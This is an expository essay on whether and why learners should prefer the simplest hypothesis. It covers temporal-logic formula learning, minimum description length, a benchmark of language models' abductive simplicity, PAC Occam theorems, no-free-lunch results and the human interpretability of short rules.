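Engineers often want a rule they can read, and a diagram of states may not help them much. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) instead search for formulas in *linear temporal logic*, a standard language for describing how a system behaves over time. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as X p ("p holds at the next moment"), F p ("p holds now or later"), G p ("p holds from now on") and p U q ("p holds until q does, and q eventually holds"). They measure a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas.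 For example, ¬open U card has size 4, because its subformulas are "open", "¬open", "card" and the whole formula.

They check whether any formula of size 1 fits the examples, then size 2, and so on. They translate each check into a *satisfiability problem*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of constraints. For a formula of size n, the variables describe a diagram with n numbered nodes. One variable might mean "node 4 is the operator U", and another "the left part of node 4 is node 2". Other variables record whether each subformula holds at each moment of each example. The constraints ensure that the diagram is a proper formula, that the operators have their usual meanings, and that the whole formula is true of every positive example and false of every negative one.

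Satisfiability is NP-hard too, but programs called SAT solvers can solve many problems with millions of variables. If the solver finds a suitable assignment, the learner can read the formula from it; if the solver shows that none exists, the learner tries the next larger size. The first formula found is therefore one of the shortest that fit.

Suppose a log records when someone shows a valid card at a door and when the door is open:

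| Visit | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | card | open | | good |
| B | card | open | – | | good |
| C | – | open | card | | bad |
| D | open | – | – | | bad |
| E | – | – | card | open | good |

With only visits A to D, no formula of size 1 or 2 fits, but card ∨ X card, which has size 3, does. It means that someone shows a card at the first or second moment, which is true of A and B and false of C and D only because of a coincidence in the timing. Adding visit E rules out every formula of size 3, including this one. The search can then return ¬open U card, which has size 4 and means that the door stays shut until someone shows a card. The search always returns one of the shortest formulas that fit, but the sensible rule was not among them until visit E was added.

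Every log without contradictions has at least one formula that fits. Neider and Gavran show how to build one by describing, for every pair of a good and a bad example, the first moment at which they differ. This guarantees that the search will end, but the formula is another memorised list, which they call overfitting. Their faster method finds short formulas for small groups of examples and combines them in a decision tree. It can handle hundreds of examples but may not find the shortest formula.

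### Positive examples only

In many settings nobody can collect negative examples. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that a researcher can't have a self-driving car hit pedestrians just to record bad behaviour. But without negative examples, the formula "true" fits every log, and no formula is shorter if the language has a symbol for it. The equivalent automaton has a single state and accepts every string.

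Choosing the most specific hypothesis also fails on its own, because that hypothesis accepts the recorded examples and nothing else. Roy and colleagues therefore adopt a combination that Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed in 2018. The user sets a maximum size, and the learner looks for a hypothesis within that limit that accepts all the examples and can't be made more specific without exceeding the limit or rejecting an example.

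For the four accepted strings from the first log, the learner's choice of machine depends on the limit on states. With a limit of one state, the only machine that fits accepts everything. A limit of two adds only the even-number machine, which is more specific, so the learner finds it without seeing any rejected strings. With a limit of five, the most specific machine accepts only the four recorded strings, and nothing in the examples indicates that two is the right limit.

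Roy and colleagues tested two versions of their method for learning temporal formulas on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 positive examples of each. One version learned a formula at least as specific as the original pattern in five cases, and the other did so in three. They also applied the method to simulated drone flights and found, among other things, that a change in yaw (the direction the drone faces) always came with a change in roll (its tilt to the side). This rule is short and informative, but it may describe those flights better than it describes what the drone can do.

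### Bits for the rule and bits for the exceptions

The methods so far require a hypothesis to fit every example, so a single wrong label can force the learner to choose a much more complicated one. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe methods for noisy data that look for a formula that misclassifies as few examples as possible. These methods still have to balance the number of errors against the length of the formula.

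The *minimum description length* principle puts errors and complexity in the same unit, bits. Ferré (2025), in *MADIL*, explains that the principle favours whichever model compresses the data most. In its two-part form, the learner minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis.

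Suppose a log has 1,000 visits, and someone who knows the facts about each visit wants to know whether the door opened each time. One rule takes 10 bits to write down and is wrong about 10 visits. Another takes 150 bits and is right about all of them. With the first rule, we also have to identify the exceptions. Stating how many there are takes about 10 bits, since the number could be anything from 0 to 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 visits out of 1,000, so identifying the right ones takes another log₂(2.6 × 10²³) ≈ 78 bits.

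| Description | Rule | How many exceptions | Which ones | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short rule with 10 exceptions | 10 | 10 | 78 | 98 |
| Exact rule | 150 | 10 | 0 | 160 |
| No rule, just a list of answers | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The short rule is the better choice even though it doesn't fit every entry in the log. It would still be better with 20 exceptions, at about 158 bits, but with 21 the exact rule would be better.

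This calculation doesn't show that the ten exceptions are errors in the log. If they all happened during fire drills, and the log records drills, a condition about drills might add 30 bits to the rule but save the 78 bits for naming the exceptions, so the total would fall to 50 bits. The principle leaves exceptions unexplained only when no available explanation is shorter than a list of them. The available explanations depend on the language, as Kolmogorov complexity does.

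The principle also gives little guidance when there are few records. The card lock had six recorded visits and 82 candidate rules in the language of conjunctions. If the rules all have codes of equal length, naming one takes log₂ 82 ≈ 6.4 bits. Listing the six answers takes only 6 bits, so even the intended rule, V∧D, doesn't compress the log. With 1,000 visits, listing the answers would take 1,000 bits, while naming a rule that fits them all would still take 6.4.

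Ferré used the principle to search for rules in the ARC grid puzzles. Ferré's program breaks the input and output grids into parts, such as a background colour and a repeated shape, and prefers the decompositions that compress the grids most. This makes the search efficient enough to find complex rules in under a minute on one processor. But the program solved only 7% of the puzzles in a 2024 competition, where the best methods reached 55%. It can only combine patterns and functions that someone has supplied, so a rule that needs a missing pattern may have no short description.

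### Whether language models find the simplest explanation

Language models don't usually run a search that guarantees the shortest answer, so researchers have to measure how close they come. Sun and Saparov (2025) built INABHYD, a benchmark for this, in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* Each problem describes a small invented world as a tree of concepts with made-up names. The generator hides some of the facts and lists observations that follow from them. The model must propose hypotheses to explain the observations.

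In one of the easiest problems with several hidden facts, the model learns that Amy, Barbara, Debra, Edward and Pamela are dalpists, and that dalpists are liquid, moderate and brown. It also receives nine observations:

- Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rompuses.
- Barbara, Debra and Edward are rainy.
- Jerry is liquid, moderate and brown.

The hidden facts are that dalpists are rompuses, that dalpists are rainy, and that Jerry is a dalpist. Together with the known facts, they explain all nine observations.

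Sun and Saparov score the answers in three ways. *Weak accuracy* is the share of answers that explain every observation. *Strong accuracy* is the share that match the hidden facts exactly. The third score, *quality*, is zero if an answer leaves any observation unexplained. Otherwise it is

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hidden fact),

where a use is one appearance as a premise in the proof of an observation. In their worked example, the three hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each has three uses, so the average is 3. The proposed answer keeps the first two but replaces the third with separate statements that rats are mammals, squirrels are mammals and cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, an average of 2, so the quality is 2/3, or about 0.67.

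The researchers tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4. On problems with one hidden fact and the simplest kind of tree, every model scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. With several hidden facts, adding a second level to the tree dropped most models from above 80% to below 50%. On trees with four levels, all the models in the main comparison explained every observation at least 20% of the time, but their strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better. On the smaller trees, their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew.

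Some of the errors are familiar kinds of irrelevant structure. In one problem, a model was told that dropants are gompers, but it answered both that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy. The second statement follows from the first. Other answers repeated observations as hypotheses, producing a memorised list. Under weak accuracy, repeating all nine observations in the dalpist problem would count as explaining them, but the quality would be 0.3 because each hypothesis would be used only once.

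Strong accuracy has a different problem. It counts only the generator's answer as correct, even when another is just as simple. In one published example with a four-level tree, Linda, Jason and Janet are tumpuses and all three are brown. The hidden fact is that tumpuses are brown. But all tumpuses are felpers, so "felpers are brown" explains the same observations with the same number of statements, and nothing in the problem contradicts it. This answer would still be counted as wrong. One could defend the generator's choice as more specific, but that is a separate preference from simplicity.

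Those two answers would get the same quality score, but a less direct explanation can also score higher than a more direct one. The formula counts how often an answer reuses its hypotheses, and longer proofs can increase that number. In the dalpist problem, suppose a model answers that *rompuses* are rainy, where the hidden fact is that dalpists are. It still proposes three hypotheses, but explaining why Barbara is rainy now takes an extra step, from dalpist to rompus to rainy, so "dalpists are rompuses" is used six times instead of three. The total rises from 10 uses to 13, and the quality is 1.3, higher than the hidden facts' score of 1.

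Sun and Saparov compared the score with human judgment on 100 problems, each with three candidate answers. In 79% of cases, the highest-scoring answer was the one that most of the three annotators preferred, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and 33% for chance. But the annotators were told to choose a concise answer that explained the observations, so the comparison supports the score as a measure of conciseness and doesn't show that people would find those answers the most helpful.

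Despite these faults, the gap between explaining the observations and explaining them simply is probably real. If every answer that explained the observations were as simple as the hidden facts, average quality would be at least as high as weak accuracy. Equally simple alternatives like "felpers are brown" wouldn't lower it. But Sun and Saparov found quality well below weak accuracy on the larger trees, so many of the answers that explained every observation must have contained hypotheses that explained little.

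## Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

People who search for the simplest hypothesis that fits usually hope that it will predict new cases correctly, or even that it is true. The best-known mathematical support for this hope comes from *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). It showed that any method that quickly finds a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the examples is also a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learner. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had defined this standard three years earlier. It requires that, with high probability, the learner's hypothesis is wrong about only a small share of new cases.

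### A guarantee for small classes

The proof assumes that someone chooses a finite class H of hypotheses before seeing any examples, that the examples come independently from a fixed source, and that future cases will come from the same source. Let ε be the error rate we can tolerate, and δ the risk we accept of being misled by the examples.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong about more than a share ε of the cases from this source. The chance that a bad hypothesis agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε.
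2. Because the examples are independent, the chance that it agrees with all m of them is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). H has at most |H| bad members, so the chance that any of them fits the whole log is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

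With that many examples, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in H that fits the log has an error rate of at most ε. The table gives the numbers for 20 yes-or-no attributes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Class | Number of hypotheses | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunctions | 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion | about 250 |
| All classifiers | 2^1,048,576 | about 7.3 million |

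The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the class's size, so 250 are enough for billions of conjunctions. For the class of all classifiers, the guarantee is useless because it requires more examples than there are distinct cases, and seeing each of the 1,048,576 cases once would already settle the rule. The guarantee doesn't help with the card lock's six records either, since even the class of 82 conjunctions of four attributes requires about 74 examples.

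Limiting description length limits the number of hypotheses, because there are fewer than 2^(b+1) descriptions of at most b bits. At ε = 0.1, each extra bit requires about seven more examples. Blumer and colleagues let the permitted length grow with the number of examples, provided that it grows more slowly. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*, explain this as compression, meaning that the hypothesis lets us reconstruct all m recorded answers from fewer than m bits. A memorised list doesn't achieve this compression, because with 20 attributes it takes 21 bits to store each example.

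### From the theorem to the razor

Step by step, the argument from this theorem to Occam's razor goes roughly like this:

1. If someone chooses a small class in advance, any member that fits enough random examples will probably be accurate on new cases.
2. Short hypotheses form a small class.
3. A short hypothesis that fits enough examples will therefore probably be accurate.
4. A long hypothesis that fits the same examples has no such guarantee.
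5. So if a short hypothesis and a long one both fit, the short one is more likely to be accurate.
6. The more accurate hypothesis is also more likely to be true.

Kearns and Vazirani describe the theorem as a formal justification of Occam's principle "in a restricted setting". In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) thinks it comes surprisingly close to justifying the principle mathematically, at least if a simple hypothesis means one with a short description.

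In the theorem, δ limits the probability that some bad hypothesis will fit the log, not the probability that the particular hypothesis we found is bad. If every member of H is bad, for example, the chance that any of them fits the log is at most 5%, but one that does fit is certain to be bad.

An accurate rule can also be false. As long as the people with valid cards all use the garage and carry no umbrellas, V∧D∧¬U is right about every actual visit, although the intended rule is V∧D. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, points out that a model known to be false can even predict better than the true one if the true one is too complicated to estimate from the available data.

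Aaronson thinks the theorem's most serious limitation is that it assumes a fixed source of examples. PAC learning is a good model of a student who prepares for an exam with last year's problems, but not of Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike any observed before. In Aaronson's view, nobody yet has a mathematical model of explanation comparable to PAC learning's model of prediction.

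### Long rules with the same guarantee

Long hypotheses can have such a guarantee too, as Shalizi shows with a deliberately strange class. Shalizi lists all possible rules in order and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than the number of examples. For m = 3 the serial number is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and for m = 5 it has 2,185 digits, so most of these rules are extremely long. With 250 examples, the class has 53 rules, one for each prime up to 250. By the formula above, 53 rules need only about 70 examples. If one of these rules fits all 250 examples, it has a better guarantee than a conjunction that fits them all.

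So the guarantee depends on how few candidates there are. It applies to short hypotheses because there are few of them, and it applies equally to any other small class chosen in advance. Sterkenburg notes that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, writing that an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. Shalizi adds that a defence of the razor should explain why it leads to the truth better than, say, a preference for theories stated with the fewest letter e's.

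*PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (Herrmann, 2020) turns this objection into a theorem. An "Anti-Occam" learner that considers only the most complex hypotheses in a finite space needs the same number of examples as an Occam learner that considers equally many simple ones. For the card lock, a learner choosing among the 82 classifiers with the longest formulas would need about 74 examples, the same as one choosing among the 82 conjunctions. If the original theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, this one would justify preferring complex ones.

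Herrmann concludes that learning requires a sufficiently small class of hypotheses and some assurance that the class contains one close to the truth. On this view, the assurance comes from an unstated assumption that the hypotheses in the original space are similar enough for a restricted set to contain a good approximation of the truth.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that "the most complex hypotheses" may not exist. Many languages let us lengthen a rule without limit and without changing its answers, as the coat rule lengthens V∧D, so no wording is the longest. We could count only the shortest wording of each rule, but finding that wording is NP-hard for some classes of rules. Shalizi sympathises with much of their reply but rejects this part. To Shalizi, the Anti-Occam learner seems well defined once we fix a language, and the original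 Occam learner depends on the language too.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis have a stronger point about whether the class contains the truth. If the true rule's description has length ℓ, an Occam learner may use any description up to length ℓᶜmᵅ, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1. This limit is never below ℓ, so the true rule is always among the candidates and the learner needs no assumption about similarity. Someone who doesn't know ℓ can start with a low limit and raise it until something fits. By contrast, Shalizi's 53 rules almost certainly don't include the true one, unless we have a special reason to expect it there.

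This practical advantage of searching in order of length isn't evidence that short rules are true, because any search order that eventually reaches every rule has the same advantage. Keinath-Esmail and Louis largely accept this. They agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms don't show that simple hypotheses are more credible, and they regard the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor as "decorative prose".

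Herrmann also thought it would be more interesting to show the converse, that every learnable class has an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial version in 1990, and Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, removed an important limitation. The result covers classes in which adding a list of exceptions to any rule gives another member of the class. Roughly, if a learner's rule is right about most of the log, we can list its few errors as exceptions. The combined rule fits every example and is short compared with the log, so it counts as an Occam hypothesis. But part of it is a memorised list, so a hypothesis can be short in this technical sense and still contain irrelevant structure.

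### No free lunch

A learner has to assume something about which rules are likely, and the *no-free-lunch theorem* makes this precise. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of it in the early 1990s. If all possible true rules are weighted equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen cases. With two possible answers, that accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

Suppose one learner uses V∧D to answer the card lock's ten unseen cases, and a contrary learner gives the opposite answer each time. If V∧D is the true rule, the first learner gets all ten right and the contrary learner gets none. The scores are reversed if the true rule is the classifier that fits the log but disagrees with V∧D on all ten unseen cases. Averaged over all 1,024 classifiers that fit the log, each learner gets five out of ten right.

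The result also applies to more sophisticated methods. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert imagines two scientists who have the same set of learning methods. One uses whichever method did best on held-out examples, and the other uses whichever did worst. Without assumptions about the world, we have no reason to prefer the first scientist's hypothesis.

The theorem refutes the claim that preferring simple hypotheses improves predictions whatever the world is like. Sterkenburg explains that Pedro Domingos used it in 1999 to argue against the idea that when two hypotheses have the same error on the examples, the simpler one will probably make fewer errors on new cases. For every situation where that is true, there is another where the more complex hypothesis does better.

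But the theorem doesn't conflict with the guarantee for small classes, because that guarantee is relative to a class that someone has already chosen. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald distinguish a general procedure, such as "choose the hypothesis in your class that fits best", from the complete learner we get by supplying a particular class. The theorem applies to complete learners, so we can still show that the procedure is good relative to any suitable class, even though no class is good in every situation.

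The theorem also does not show that simplicity fails in our world. If every classifier has the same weight, the answers behave like separate coin tosses, and past answers carry no information about new ones. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf write in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that learning is possible only if we exclude such artificial cases. Most people would exclude them without hesitation, but their reasons come from their beliefs about the world, not from learning theory.

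### A defence of simple classes

Sterkenburg accepts most of these criticisms and defends a more modest claim. It concerns classes of hypotheses instead of individual ones, and it measures simplicity by VC dimension, the number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. By a central theorem of learning theory, the VC dimension d of a class is finite exactly when some learner can guarantee, for every source of examples, that it will probably come close to the best hypothesis in the class. Apart from a constant factor, the guaranteed margin of error is

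√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m).

Unlike the earlier theorem, this result doesn't require any hypothesis to fit the log perfectly, so it also covers logs with errors.

If we want the guarantee, we need a class with a finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. We should therefore express what we already know about a problem as a simple class, as far as we can, but this argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

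The qualification "to the extent that we can" is essential. A class with a single hypothesis has a VC dimension of zero and the best possible guarantee, but it leaves nothing to learn. A small class may also contain no good hypothesis, in which case finding one close to the best in the class is of little use. Since the theory gives better guarantees for smaller classes, we have to use our knowledge of the subject to avoid making them too small.

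The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that guarantees of this kind concern passive prediction, whereas people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the source of future cases. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit of the whole framework. The defence also doesn't help us choose between V∧D and D∧¬U, because both belong to the same class.

In 2026 Sterkenburg extended the argument to problems where no small class seems adequate. The class of all polynomial curves, for example, has infinite VC dimension. *Regularization* handles such classes by accepting a slightly worse fit to get a simpler hypothesis. In the version that Sterkenburg defends, we divide the class into a sequence of subclasses. The learner then picks the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of its error on the examples and a penalty that rises with the VC dimension of its subclass.

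Suppose we have 100 subclasses with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, each containing the one before, and δ = 0.05. We can compare the guaranteed margin with the one we get by choosing the best fit from the largest subclass.

| Where the best hypothesis first appears | Margin with the penalty, compared with best fit alone |
| --- | --- |
| 1st subclass | about 71% smaller |
| 25th subclass | about 44% smaller |
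| 100th subclass | about 2% larger |

The margin is smaller than the one for the whole class in 95 of the 100 subclasses. We gain a lot if a good hypothesis appears early and lose very little if it doesn't. If the margin for the whole class was already too large to be useful, a slightly larger one doesn't help, but we will probably notice the problem. A low error in an early subclass suggests the hypothesis is good, while a high error or a choice from a late subclass suggests we should reconsider the sequence.

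Sterkenburg admits that the proof is incomplete because, although choosing the best fit without a penalty can't give this kind of guarantee for a class with infinite VC dimension, nobody has ruled out that a quite different method could.

The more important objection is that we choose the sequence. Sterkenburg discusses work by Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, who compared guarantees for a "simple world", where the truth lies in the smaller of two classes, and a "complex world", where it lies in the larger. Regularization had the better guarantee in the simple world but the worse one in the complex world. Norton would say that the method works only when our sequence matches the facts. Sterkenburg replies that a strategy can be clever even if we don't know whether the sequence matches the facts, because the possible gain is much greater than the possible loss.

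That seems right as a defence of having a sequence and penalising its later members, but it doesn't determine which hypotheses should come first. Someone who put elaborate rules in the early subclasses would get guarantees of the same form if the VC dimensions were the same.

### Akaike, Kelly and Bayes

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994) based a different defence on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A flexible family of curves can fit accidental noise as well as the underlying trend, so its fit to past data exaggerates how well it will predict new data. Under certain conditions, we can correct for this on average by subtracting the number of adjustable parameters:

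estimated predictive accuracy = ln L − k.

Here L is the probability of the data according to the best-fitting curve in the family, and k is the number of parameters. Suppose ln L is 0.6 higher for the best parabola than for the best line. The penalty for the parabola's extra parameter is 1, so we should expect the line to predict better. If ln L were 3 higher, we should choose the parabola.

Forster and Sober themselves raised the *subfamily problem*. After seeing the data, someone could draw a curve through every point and call it a family with one member. This family receives no penalty because it has nothing to adjust. The usual answer is that the correction works on average for families we choose before seeing the data, so this guarantee, too, depends on a prior choice. According to Sterkenburg, most philosophers now think that such criteria can't explain, for example, why astronomers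 should have preferred Copernicus's system to Ptolemy's.

Kelly argues that preferring simpler hypotheses keeps us on the most direct path to the truth. Suppose a lock has an unknown number of special exceptions. Each will eventually appear in the log, but nobody knows when. A learner who follows Occam's razor believes only in the exceptions seen so far. Another learner has seen none but guesses that there is one. If none appears for long enough, this learner must switch to "none" or risk being wrong forever. If an exception then appears, the learner must switch back, making two changes of mind where the Occam learner makes only one.

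This argument assumes neither a simple world nor random sampling. But it doesn't make "no exceptions" more probable at any particular time, and both learners eventually reach the truth. Norton classifies this kind of reason as economy of search. Finding the truth is itself an aim of inquiry, but the benefit of finding it with fewer detours is at least partly practical.

Bayesians can build a preference for simplicity into their starting probabilities, for example by making the probability of a hypothesis with a b-bit description proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. In the language L from the discussion of Kolmogorov complexity, V∧D is one bit shorter than D∧¬U, so it starts out twice as probable. In the language M, V∧D is 20 bits longer, so D∧¬U starts out about a million times as probable. Both rules fit all six records in the log, so the log changes neither ratio.

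Hypotheses must eventually become less probable as they get longer. If there are infinitely many hypotheses and their probabilities add up to 1, only finitely many can have a probability above, say, one in a billion, so every hypothesis beyond some length must fall below that level. But someone could still give the million shortest hypotheses almost no probability, so this argument doesn't support Occam's razor for the hypotheses people actually compare.

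The most ambitious version, which Ray Solomonoff began to develop in the 1960s, uses such weights for all computable ways of predicting a sequence. Its defenders often say that the choice of language stops mattering once there is enough evidence. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite two objections. Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that the method contains a hidden assumption that we need to consider only predictions a computer could make. Sven Neth raised a dilemma in 2023: the defence against language dependence relies on an ideal calculation that no computer can carry out, but anyone who wants actual predictions has to use computable approximations.

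Another Bayesian argument needs no initial preference for simple hypotheses. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) credits the physicist David MacKay with observing that comparing classes of hypotheses by how well they predicted the data already penalises complexity. For the card lock, suppose we compare the class of conjunctions with the class of all classifiers, and treat the members of each class as equally probable.

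| Class | Members | Members that fit the log | Probability of the recorded answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunctions | 82 | 3 | 3.7% |
| All classifiers | 65,536 | 1,024 | 1.6% |

The log is about 2.3 times as probable under the class of conjunctions as under the larger class, because the larger class spreads its probability over many more possible logs. This is evidence for the smaller class, but any other set of 82 classifiers with three that fit would get the same support, however complex its members were. The calculation also gives no reason to choose between two rules that both fit, such as V∧D and V∧D∧¬U, since each gives the recorded answers a probability of 1.

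### Evidence from decision trees and neural networks

A preference for simplicity could still help with the problems people actually face, even if it can't help with all possible ones. Sterkenburg cites experiments by Schaffer (1993) and Geoffrey Webb (1996) that tested this on decision trees. Schaffer found that methods for keeping trees small improved predictions on some problems and made them worse on others. Webb added branches to finished trees without changing any of their answers on the training examples, guided by the principle that similar cases tend to have the same answer rather than by simplicity. On average, the larger trees predicted new cases better. These results are evidence against always taking the smaller of two trees that fit equally well, though they don't show that complexity is good in itself.

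Neural networks seem at first to be an even clearer counterexample. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which the network that predicted best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Sterkenburg acknowledges that very large networks often learn well without explicit regularization, which neither version of the defence of simple classes explains.

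However, a network with many parameters can still compute a simple function. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025) studies this. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis summarise the results, networks are exponentially biased towards functions with short descriptions. The bias has to be that strong to make a difference, because the number of functions also grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions. If each extra bit doubles the number of functions, the probability of each function must roughly halve, or those with long descriptions will dominate.

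The networks learned simple yes-or-no functions well but did poorly on the vast majority, which are complex. Averaged over all functions, they did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Simple functions are rare. Of the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ can have a description shorter than 100 bits, which is less than one in 268 million.

Since networks succeed at so many real tasks, the rules behind those tasks probably belong mostly to this tiny group. This is the best evidence here that preferring simplicity helps in practice, though it concerns a soft bias and not a search for the very shortest hypothesis. It doesn't explain why the data people care about are so simple, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider the key question. Part of the answer may be that people tend to ignore problems for which Occam's razor doesn't work, a suggestion Sterkenburg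 mentions from a textbook by Richard Duda and colleagues.

### Two wordings of one rule

None of these arguments gives a reason to prefer V∧D to the coat rule, (V∧D∧R)∨(V∧D∧¬R). The two wordings open the door in the same four cases, so no visit could be evidence for one over the other, and they have the same error rate for every source of visits. They also belong to the same classes if we define classes by the answers their members give. A Bayesian must give them the same probability, even though one is shorter. Any advantage of V∧D must therefore come from how it helps the people who read it.

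## Why the shortest account may not be the clearest

Some accurate rules are very short but very hard to follow. In Randall Munroe's xkcd cartoon *Kolmogorov Directions* (2013), a caller asks the way from Lexington. The reply is to start from the driveway and "take every left turn that doesn't put you on a prime-numbered highway" or on a street named after a president. The speaker prefers this minimal form out of worry that step-by-step directions would have too many steps to remember. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, cite these directions as a counterexample to the idea that simpler rules are easier to understand.

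Even if the directions are correct, the driver has to classify the road at every left turn. Highway 221 is fine, because 221 = 13 × 17, but 223 is prime, and the driver has to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 to establish that. Street names are no easier to classify. On *1155*, the cartoon's page on the fan site explain xkcd, one reader points out that a Clinton Street may be named after George Clinton, an early vice president. Other readers misread the directions, for example by applying the prime-number condition to streets.

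If the route passes 20 left turns and the driver classifies each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance of arriving without a mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A list of six named turns takes longer to write down, but with 99% accuracy on each turn, the chance rises to about 94%. The list also makes mistakes easier to notice. A driver who never reaches Mill Road knows something has gone wrong, whereas a driver on the wrong route can still follow the short directions at every junction.

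### The work of applying a rule

Kolmogorov complexity counts the bits in a program but not the steps it takes to run. Description length therefore omits the work of applying a rule, which a person must repeat for every new case. If the language has a short expression for something the person must already know, such as the names of the presidents, description length omits that knowledge too.

One rule for the card lock is to read the four facts about a visitor as a binary number, in the order V, D, U, R, and open the door if the number is at least 12. The numbers from 12 to 15 are 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, so this rule opens the door for the same visitors as V∧D. It is short in a language with arithmetic, but a guard using it would have to do a calculation for each visitor, and might never notice that the umbrella and the coat make no difference.

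A short computer program can also be slow to run. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) note in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that most systems for learning logic programs have considered only the length of the program's text. Given an efficient sorting method and an inefficient one, such a system will return the inefficient one if its text is shorter.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, propose a measure of this work, which they call *cognitive cost*. They list the statements that someone would have to evaluate when applying a rule to a case, and count the symbols in all of them. To find a legal move in noughts and crosses, for example, a person starts with a board, which takes ten symbols (one for "board" and one for each square):

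- The question "which board can follow this one?" takes 12 symbols.
- The answer, which contains both boards, takes 21.
- The result "true" takes 1.

The cost is therefore 34. A rule that requires many such steps has a high cost even if its text is short.

This measure is closer to what a reader has to do, but it is still rough. It treats all symbols alike, and it doesn't count the work inside a step that the language treats as basic. If "is prime" were a basic term, Munroe's directions would count as little work. The work also depends on what a particular person has learned to do without effort, as Harman and colleagues argued about their own count of steps.

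### Following a rule, believing it and using it

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three ways a rule can be interpretable. It is syntactically interpretable if a person can follow it, epistemically interpretable if it agrees with what that person knows, and pragmatically interpretable if it serves their purpose.

Munroe's directions fail because they are hard to follow. Anyone with a calendar can apply the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but that rule conflicts with what people know about the weather. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a forecast to explain a coming change.

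On this view, people must understand a rule before they can check it against what they know, and the rule must pass that check before it can serve their purpose. The second requirement seems too strong, because a true rule that contradicts a false belief may be the one most worth having.

How much detail is useful also depends on the purpose. The rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to recognise elephants, but someone who has never seen one will learn more from a description that also says they are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears.

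Fürnkranz and colleagues give a similar example from a standard set of mushroom records. A short rule, that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous, covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A rule with five conditions (a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring) covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The researchers find the longer rule more convincing, though a forager might well prefer to check one feature instead of five.

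They call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it.

Earlier studies of whether people do better with small models seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested how people used models and found that they answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently with larger ones. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which of two models they found more understandable. The students preferred larger models on a subject they probably knew something about (labour) and smaller ones on a subject they probably didn't (contact lenses).

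### Which rules people find plausible

To test whether people find short rules more plausible, Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five online experiments with 390 participants in the United States, Britain and Canada, who made 2,958 judgments. Learning algorithms produced the rules, which concerned traffic deaths in different countries, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose topics that people could understand without special knowledge but couldn't judge reliably, so that participants would have to rely on common sense.

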